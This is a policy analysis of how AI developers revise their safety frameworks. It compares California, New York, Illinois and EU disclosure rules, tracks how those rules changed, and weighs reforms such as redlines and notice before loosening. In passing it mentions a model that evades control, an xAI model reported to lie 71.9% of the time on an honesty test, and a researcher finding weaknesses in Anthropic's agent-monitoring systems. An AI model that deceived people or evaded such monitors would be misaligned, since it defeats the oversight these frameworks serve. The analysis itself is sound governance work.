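On this evidence, both explanations are partly right. The developers learn, but they seem quicker to write a lesson into the framework when it reduces their duties than when it adds to them. OpenAI's promised revision will be a good test, because the company already knows what it would add. If the third version requires monitoring during tests and keeps the rule on halting development at Critical, that would count against the relief explanation. If OpenAI leaves the monitoring in blog posts and weakens the halting rule,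 the revision would be hard to explain as learning.

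## What does the law require of a developer that changes its framework?

Three American states and the European Union now require a developer that changes its safety framework to disclose the change and give a reason, but none requires it to get permission. The state laws punish a developer for breaking its framework but not for loosening it, so a developer that expects to break a promise can usually avoid a penalty by rewriting the promise first.

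### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), places its framework duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They and their affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before. Like the federal order of 2023, which used the same computing threshold, the law could miss a small but efficient model.

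The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. The list does not include manipulation of public opinion.

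A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for model weights and the risks of internal use. Another of the ten is how the developer revises the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

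SB 53 does not define a material modification, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Anthropic, for example, called its 2025 footnote on insiders a minor edit, but its critics disagreed. Under SB 53, the developer would make the first judgment about whether such an edit was material, and if it decided the edit was not, it would not have to provide a justification.

SB 53 also doesn't require a changelog or a redline, or that the developer keep the old version online. It sets no standard for the justification, so a poor reason seems to be enough. A dishonest one could break the law, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule also covers statements about voluntary policies. If a company falsely claimed to be following one, the state could sue over the claim, though probably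 not over the failure to follow the policy.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York has also revised its law. The State Senate passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025 (Gounardes, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. Twenty days later, its sponsor introduced a bill to replace the main article with one much closer to California's law. Hochul signed that bill on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final law takes effect on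 January 1, 2027.

The table compares the *Responsible AI safety and education act* as the legislature passed it (New York State Senate, 2025) with the text that replaced it (New York State Senate, 2026).

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
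| Content of the framework | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm | A detailed description of how the developer handles ten topics |
| Dangerous releases | Banned if they would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Material changes | Publish the new text; no reason needed | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Record of revisions | Keep the dated record while the model is deployed, plus five years | No such duty |
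| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders possible | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The final text clearly loosens the rules on releases, but neither version is stricter overall on revisions. A developer must now explain a material change, which wasn't required before, but it no longer has to keep the dated record that would let an investigator reconstruct what it had promised on a given day. An even earlier draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* as introduced in March 2025, also mentioned audit reports and employee protections, both of which had been removed by June.

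New York's final law still differs from California's in a few ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which sounds more demanding than California's requirement to describe an approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and might require developers to send it their frameworks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has led on cybersecurity enforcement for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

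New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A developer that doesn't file pays $1,000 a day. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement only has to list names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so loosening a framework would not affect the filing.

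### What auditors in Illinois will check

Illinois will require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the other two states do not. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and parts of it take effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework begin on January 1, 2028.

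Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

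The audit covers the law's section on frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). That section requires developers to publish and justify material changes, so auditors will have to examine revisions as well as compliance. They can check whether the developer treated the right edits as material and met the deadline. The section also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare a published justification with the company's internal records, which an outsider reading a changelog cannot do.

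Auditors will not have to judge whether a change was wise. Suppose a developer promises monthly security tests, in March changes the promise to yearly tests, and then runs one test a year. The law doesn't specify which version an auditor should apply when the text changes during the year, but the natural choice is the one in force at the time, and under that version the developer would pass.

### The EU Code's rules on updates

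Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of trouble. The signs that Samwald and colleagues list include serious incidents, a planned change to model development that could make the models' risks unacceptable, a model that gains materially different abilities, and safeguards that become less effective.

The assessment has two parts. In the first, the company asks whether the framework suits its models, including those it expects to build or release over the next 12 months. In the second, it lists each time it has failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, explains why, and plans remedies for any failure that might happen again. State law has no equivalent of this list, though an Illinois auditor may produce something like it.

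The company must write a changelog with reasons for every update, material or not, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. Signatories also keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The Code also limits what a revision can contain. A framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art", so a company can't comply simply by announcing that it has dropped a standard practice. This limit might weaken if all the leading developers dropped the same practice, since that practice could arguably stop being part of the state of the art.

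| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Material change | Material change | Material change | Any update |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 5 business days after confirmation |
| Reasons required | Justification | Justification | Justification | Changelog with reasons |
| Who sees the text | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary |
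| Approval or notice | Notice | Notice | Notice, plus a yearly audit | Notice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Code itself; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties apply both to violating a framework and to failing to publish a change to it. The EU fine is for breaching the AI Act, not the Code.

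### A category removed a week before release

Suppose that a large developer has signed the EU Code. On March 1, 2028, it deletes cyberattacks from the risks its framework covers, and on March 8 it releases a new model that is subject to all four sets of rules.

| Date in 2028 | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| February 23 | Under the EU Code, a company must have confirmed its framework by now, two weeks before release |
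| March 8 | The AI Office must have the unredacted new text and changelog; the three states require a public report on the model |
| March 31 | The three states require the new framework and a justification |
| Next annual audit | An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer met these duties |

In the United States, the public might not see the new framework until 23 days after the release. But the report due on March 8 must summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, so a careful reader might notice that the report no longer mentions cyberattacks.

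Whether the deletion is itself illegal depends on the regime. In the three states, an Attorney General could argue that a framework has to manage catastrophic risks, and that these include cyberattacks by a model acting alone. The developer could reply that the law requires it to describe its approach to ten topics, not to include a section on every danger, and a court would have to decide. If the developer had removed manipulation from its framework instead, the states would have little basis to object, because their definitions of catastrophic risk don't include it.

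Deleting either cyberattacks or manipulation would breach the EU Code, because both are among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The developer may also have missed the February 23 deadline, though the Code is unclear about whether that date applies to a revision or only to the original framework.

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to stop the release. The Attorneys General can sue for money, but the laws mention no court orders against a launch, although officials may have other powers under other laws. An employee who manages safety risks could warn the Attorney General on March 1, a week before the release. The California and Illinois laws would protect that employee from retaliation if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law or creating a serious danger.

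Under New York's 2025 text, a developer would have had to publish its framework before deploying a model, so the public would probably have learned of the deletion by March 8. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to block the release, arguing that it posed an unreasonable risk.

The European Commission is in the best position to act because it can order a recall. But the Code doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer, and the changelog might not arrive until release day, so the Commission would probably be acting after the release.

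If the developer instead skips the cyberattack tests its framework promises, releases the model on March 8 and deletes the promise on March 15, it has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million in each state. The model and the missing tests are the same in both cases, so the developer is liable only because it edited the document too late. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to publish any change that loosens their frameworks 30 days before the change takes effect. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to publish changes before they take effect, but sets no minimum wait.

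### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

A common worry about these laws is that they discourage companies from making specific promises. If a company can be fined for breaking "we will test every model monthly", its lawyers will prefer "we test models as appropriate", which is almost impossible to break. The public could end up with a binding document that has fewer specific commitments than the voluntary one it replaced.

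An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and kept practices that go further in its voluntary framework. In the legal document, it wrote that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not commit it to doing so.

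Developers were writing vaguer promises before they faced any penalty. Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" in February 2025 and xAI did the same in August, both before California's governor signed SB 53. The law's fines alone are probably too small to change much about how a large company words its framework, although lawsuits and bad publicity could make a clear promise riskier.

A law can set minimum content for frameworks so that a developer can't escape obligations by leaving them out, but how well this works depends on the minimum. The sentence "We consult outside experts where appropriate" arguably meets California's minimum, because it describes an approach to outside assessment. It probably fails in New York, where the developer has to describe in detail how it handles the subject. It would not be enough in the EU, because the Code requires independent evaluators unless an exception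 applies, whatever the developer's framework contains.

Signatories of the EU Code must define measurable risk tiers, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A company can still choose weak tiers, but it has to write down something that an official can test. Minimum content requirements therefore address much of the objection in Europe but little of it in California, where they mostly prevent a developer from skipping a topic. New York's first text had a stricter rule than either state has now, because it required protections that would reduce the risk if they worked.

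Researchers could test the worry that enforcement makes frameworks vaguer by comparing how the documents developers file under the new laws and their voluntary ones change after New York's law takes effect. If the worry is right, developers would probably soften the filed documents more than the voluntary ones.

### Filings and enforcement by December 2026

Most of these duties had barely begun by December 2026. California's Attorney General had been able to sue over a broken framework for about eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for four months. New York's penalties start in January 2027. Illinois's law doesn't require a framework until 2028, so the state cannot punish a developer for breaking one before then.

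OpenAI's governance document, the clearest filing so far, serves as both the company's framework under California law and its public summary under the EU Code. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are both exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first anonymized report on incidents is due by January 1, 2027, when New York and Illinois begin requiring disclosure statements.

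The state laws may not last in their present form. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The states also planned to revise their own rules. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It must consider new evidence and whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Starting in 2028, New York's office must report any updates it recommends to the state's law, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same for its state starting in 2029. In each state, the legislature would have to act on the advice for the law to change.

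## How can version histories be used to hold developers and states to account?

A version history has an effect only if people use it. Someone has to keep every version, notice a new one, work out what it allows that the last one didn't, ask its author for reasons, and impose consequences for a bad answer. Different groups now do these jobs for AI frameworks, mostly without coordinating. They do the earlier jobs fairly well, but few can impose consequences.

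### Keeping the old versions

A developer can remove old versions from its own website, so outside copies matter. METR keeps an index of company frameworks, and a copy of it on Longterm Wiki shows links to earlier versions beside current ones. Web archives such as the Wayback Machine also save many of these pages, but they may miss files that nobody submitted.

ETO's *AGORA*, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stores the text of safety frameworks, along with laws and standards from around the world. Its editors warn above their copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework that they may have omitted footnotes and tables. Omitting footnotes would be a serious gap for Anthropic's version 2.2, because the whole dispute over that version was about a footnote. AGORA based its summary of the UK government's Seoul commitments on a copy from September 2024, before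 the government added the later signatories. The archive is useful for finding documents, but its copies are not a version history. ETO's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* describes plans to add documents faster with teams from Purdue, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

Archives can also close. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to the terms of online services, has checked 56 documents from 12 AI providers twice a day since November 2025. A larger collection, which began as a university research project and passed to volunteers, tracked 48 AI services until December 1, 2025. Another, on terms that online platforms set for businesses, ended in August 2024. A gap of a few months in tracking could hide a promise that a company added and then removed.

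### A tracker's false alarms

Software can monitor far more pages than people can. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and tracks documents including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists 22 entries for that document between July 4 and September 30, not counting the first snapshot. If each entry were a revision, OpenAI would have been rewriting the framework about every four days.

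Fifteen of the entries describe changes to the web page rather than to the framework's content, such as new links to other OpenAI articles, a reformatted page title, or the word "Loading…" appearing or disappearing. Two more entries report no material change, and the last five give only the number of sentences modified.

The tracker monitored OpenAI's announcement page, which ConductAtlas (2026) lists as its source, instead of the framework itself. The software divided that page into eight sentences, while the framework is a separate file of about 20 pages linked from the page. As a result, the tracker produced false alarms, and it would probably have missed a real revision if OpenAI had replaced the file without changing the announcement.

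Some of the summaries were misleading as well. The service reported on August 27 that OpenAI had added an entry on the Hugging Face incident to its framework, and on September 4 that OpenAI had removed it. The entry was an item in a list of recent articles, which had since been updated, but someone who read only these summaries might think OpenAI had written its best-known safety failure into the framework and deleted it eight days later. ConductAtlas did rate both changes as low in severity, and noted in the September entry that the framework was unchanged in substance.

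In October, ConductAtlas ran a newer version of its software on the two captures behind its September 5 entry and found the same text in both. Its *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdraws the entry and leaves a dated explanation in its place. Developers could correct errors in their own changelogs the same way.

Better software would remove most of these false alarms, but someone would still have to judge which real changes matter. In June 2026, OpenAI cut three sentences about feedback and testing from its Safety Standards page. ConductAtlas (2026) concluded that the stated commitments had not materially changed. That conclusion may be right, but a reader would have to check it.

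### Interpreting changes and asking for reasons

Campaign groups and journalists do much of the work of reading version histories. The Midas Project logs changes to company safety policies and apparent violations of them on its Watchtower site. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of these cases.

One case involves Google, which released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. The mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework at the time, Google DeepMind promised a new assessment whenever an update materially improved performance. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published one. A spokesperson replied that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released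 Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it.

Nine weeks after the upgrade, Google DeepMind narrowed that promise in version 3.1 of its framework, so that better performance alone no longer requires a full reassessment. The timing doesn't prove that the dispute led to the edit. Watchdogs would learn more by keeping the log of apparent violations and the version history together. A reader who didn't know about the complaint would probably take the edit for a technical adjustment, and the complaint itself doesn't show that the rule has since changed.

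In other cases, whether a developer complied depends on how its framework is interpreted. By Gallagher's account, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty, and a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It could also have cited the framework's wording, which describes thresholds that the company "may" use. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity but argued that its framework was ambiguous about whether this required safeguards against misalignment. Two outside critics found the text clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

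Reviewers with inside access can check a developer's conduct as well as its written policies. Early in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that comparing policy versions could not have revealed.

It is harder to ensure that developers face consequences for giving a weak reason. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. That conclusion is too broad for OpenAI, whose framework still promises to halt development at Critical. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change but still ranked it first, with a C+. Anthropic had not reversed the change by early December. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)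 quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark has a stake in believing that, but five of the nine companies answered the survey, whereas early editions had attracted little interest.

### What older archives achieved

People have tracked changes to privacy policies and terms of service for much longer than changes to AI safety frameworks. In February 2009, the consumer blog The Consumerist noticed that Facebook had deleted a line saying that its rights to users' material ended when they removed it. Users protested, and Facebook restored the old terms within days. The protest worked because millions of people saw a threat to their own photographs. Few customers have such a direct interest in whether a developer tests its models every three months or every six.

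Archives have been more useful for revealing trends than for stopping them. For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), Amos, Acar and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to collect more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites. They found that policies had doubled in length over two decades and consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. They could identify these omissions because other researchers had measured the tracking independently.

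AI frameworks have the advantage of being few enough for people to read in full, but outsiders cannot see a developer's internal tests the way they can detect a tracker on a website. Testing from outside still works where a model's behavior is public. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and recorded which requests they refused. Changes in the refusals revealed changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. The same approach could catch a weakened filter on a released product, but not a skipped evaluation or a lapse in security.

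### How a record can fail

The simplest failure is a silent edit, in which a company replaces a file without changing its address or version number. An archive can catch this by storing a hash of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. The hash has to be computed from the framework itself, not the page that links to it.

Changelogs can also omit changes. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned readers not to rely on the list of changes in OpenAI's second version. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized Anthropic in May 2025 for dropping its promise to define tests for the next safety level. Its editors later clarified that a redline linked from the company's version-history page discussed the change. The criticism was still fair, because readers shouldn't have to open the redline to learn that the company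 had dropped a promise.

A company can also move a commitment into a document that is easier to change. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. METR's index links to a copy dated March 2026, more than two months after the law took effect, so readers need an earlier copy to see what Anthropic first promised California. Anthropic's Roadmap is a less worrying example because it has its own archive. GovAI notes that at the automated research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals, which it can lower without issuing a new policy, but outsiders can see in the archive when it does. There is no such archive for OpenAI's 30-minute rule or Anthropic's 14-day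 wait.

Redactions cause a different problem, because a reader can't tell whether a hidden passage has changed. Samadi (2026) notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarize its public disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. A summary is harder to compare across versions than a text with black bars, which at least show where something is missing. The public summary of OpenAI's EU framework has the same weakness.

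### Laws against misleading customers and investors

Besides the new duties to publish frameworks, American companies face older laws against misleading people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices, and it has used old policy versions as evidence. In 2004, it charged Gateway Learning, which sold a reading program, with renting out customers' data after promising not to. It also objected that the company had applied a revised privacy policy to data collected under the old one. Gateway Learning settled. In 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be illegal.

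This reasoning fits safety frameworks poorly. Gateway Learning's customers had handed over their data because they relied on the old promise, whereas most promises in a framework concern future models. The people a dangerous model would harm may never have been customers. The FTC would also have to argue that a promise to pause affects someone's decision to buy a subscription, and the developer would reply that it had always warned the policy might change. The FTC would have a better case against a false claim about current practice, such as a developer saying it tests every model before release when it does not.

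Investors have stronger rights. Under federal securities law, they can sue over a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor if the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. They generally don't have to prove intent if the statement was in the documents for a public share offering. Warnings can also be misleading. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had. Anthropic amended a similar warning about accelerating research in its filings, which suggests that this kind of liability can lead companies to disclose information.

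These rules often don't cover safety promises because the promises are too vague. In 2017, the same court ruled that investors could not sue Hewlett-Packard over its code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken, because such codes are aspirational. A developer could make the same argument about much of its framework. To sue, investors must also have lost money, and loosening a framework may raise the share price if it speeds up a product's release.

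Both bodies of law have a more basic limit. A company that truthfully announces it has dropped a safeguard is probably safe from both, because an open announcement misleads nobody. The laws still give companies a reason to keep their records honest, and archived versions can prove what a company was claiming on a given day.

### Laws that restrain governments

American agencies must explain changes in policy. In 2004, the Federal Communications Commission decided that even a single expletive on television could be indecent, reversing its earlier leniency. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), ruling that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously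 relied on the old policy.

Most of the American changes to AI policy fall outside this rule. The rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover the president, so President Trump could revoke the 2023 order without complying with it. Courts also generally review only final agency actions with legal consequences. A challenge to the deletions the White House wants in NIST's framework would probably fail because the framework is voluntary. Outsiders also can't object to a change in the secret testing framework if they don't know it happened.

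No law requires companies to meet the *Fox* test, but it would be a good standard for them to adopt. Anthropic's version 3.0 acknowledges its main change and gives reasons for it, but says little about the people who relied on the old promise. OpenAI's version 2 would fail the test's first step, because the company dropped its promise of outside audits without listing this among its changes.

Environmental and labor law contain a stricter principle, non-regression, under which governments should not reduce existing protection. France added it to its environmental code in 2016. The next year, its highest administrative court struck down part of a decree that exempted some sports and leisure projects from environmental review. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain bars either side from reducing labor or environmental protection below its level at the end of 2020 in ways that affect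 trade or investment.

None of the AI laws compared here includes a non-regression rule, and such a rule would bind governments, not companies. If the AI Act included one, it would be hard to judge whether the EU broke it by postponing the high-risk duties, because those duties had never applied and so had not yet protected anyone. Non-regression also needs a baseline. Officials can measure how much of a pollutant is in a river, but they would struggle to show that a new testing method protects people less than the old one. The French rule is also weak because it is ordinary legislation, so Parliament can depart from it by passing a later law.

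### Notice, redlines and outside approval

If developers had to give 30 days' notice of a loosening, Anthropic could not have used its narrower footnote on insiders until June 13, 2025. It would have had to release Claude Opus 4 on May 22 under the old wording or wait another 22 days. Outsiders would have learned something from either choice about whether its security met the old standard. A developer could weaken the rule by announcing many possible loosenings, so a notice should lapse if the developer doesn't act on it within a few months. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, with the developer publishing its reasons afterward.

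Mandatory redlines are the easiest reform to defend, because they take almost no work to produce and reveal nothing that isn't already in the two versions. METR (2025) published one for its own example framework. Redlines help least when a framework is completely rewritten. When the EU recasts a directive, it attaches a table showing where each old article went. A developer could publish a similar table that marks every old commitment as kept, changed, moved or dropped. Such a table would have exposed most of the omissions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's changelogs.

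Requiring outside approval for changes is more ambitious. Gallagher compares AI frameworks with US accounting rules, which are written by an independent board under a federal regulator's supervision rather than by the companies being audited. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that AI is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. That is a good reason not to put every test in a statute, but a weaker objection to an approver who only has to judge proposals to loosen a framework. The approver would need access to secret information, technical staff and independence from the company, and no such body exists yet. Having it approve every edit would be slow, so it would make sense to limit its role to the few provisions that matter most, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for stopping.

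Developers could also attach predictions to their revisions. When Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders, it could have predicted that hired testers with an engineer's normal access would fail to take the weights within a year. If a developer makes ten such predictions, each with 90% confidence, and is well calibrated, four or more will fail only about 1% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent. That many failures would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence. Someone else should help choose the predictions, because a company could choose easy ones. This proposal would do the most for regulatory learning, because it would produce evidence for later revisions.

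### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

If developers mostly face pressure to loosen their rules, the revision procedure could make loosening harder than tightening. Developers could tighten a rule immediately, but to loosen one they would have to give notice and evidence, and perhaps get approval. American nuclear regulation already works partly this way. A power plant's operator can change the plant's emergency plan without permission if it keeps an analysis showing that the plan remains as effective. If the change would make the plan less effective, the operator needs the regulator's approval first.

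Many revisions are neither tighter nor looser overall, which makes the rule hard to apply in practice. Developers would also have a reason to bundle a loosening with a visible tightening and call the package neutral. Applying the rule to each obligation separately would help, but a regulator would still have to settle disputes about replacements, such as written arguments in place of fixed tests.

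The more serious objection is that developers who fear being locked in will promise less. Suppose a new safety test has a 60% chance of being worth 5 units to a developer and a 40% chance of being a mistake. If the developer can drop a mistaken test quickly and lose only 1 unit, the expected value of trying it is 2.6 (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1). If the procedure for dropping the test raises that loss to 10 units, the expected value is −1, and the developer won't adopt it. A rule that makes commitments harder to loosen than to tighten would then have prevented a tightening that might have worked. Public criticism can have a similar effect, because a company that breaks a precise promise looks worse than one that never made any.

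A rule that was harder to escape would presumably also add to the pressure Anthropic felt under its old policy to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes on this pressure, did not think it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

This matters more if developers can choose to promise nothing. A nuclear operator can't avoid the rule by having no emergency plan, because it needs one to keep its license. An AI developer can respond to an asymmetric rule by publishing a framework that commits it to little, unless the law sets a demanding minimum. Developers could also label a new safeguard as a trial that ends on a stated date unless they renew it. This would let them experiment without committing permanently, and the public would know the expiry date from the start. Trials would have to be limited to new safeguards, or developers could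 relabel existing commitments as trials and let them expire.
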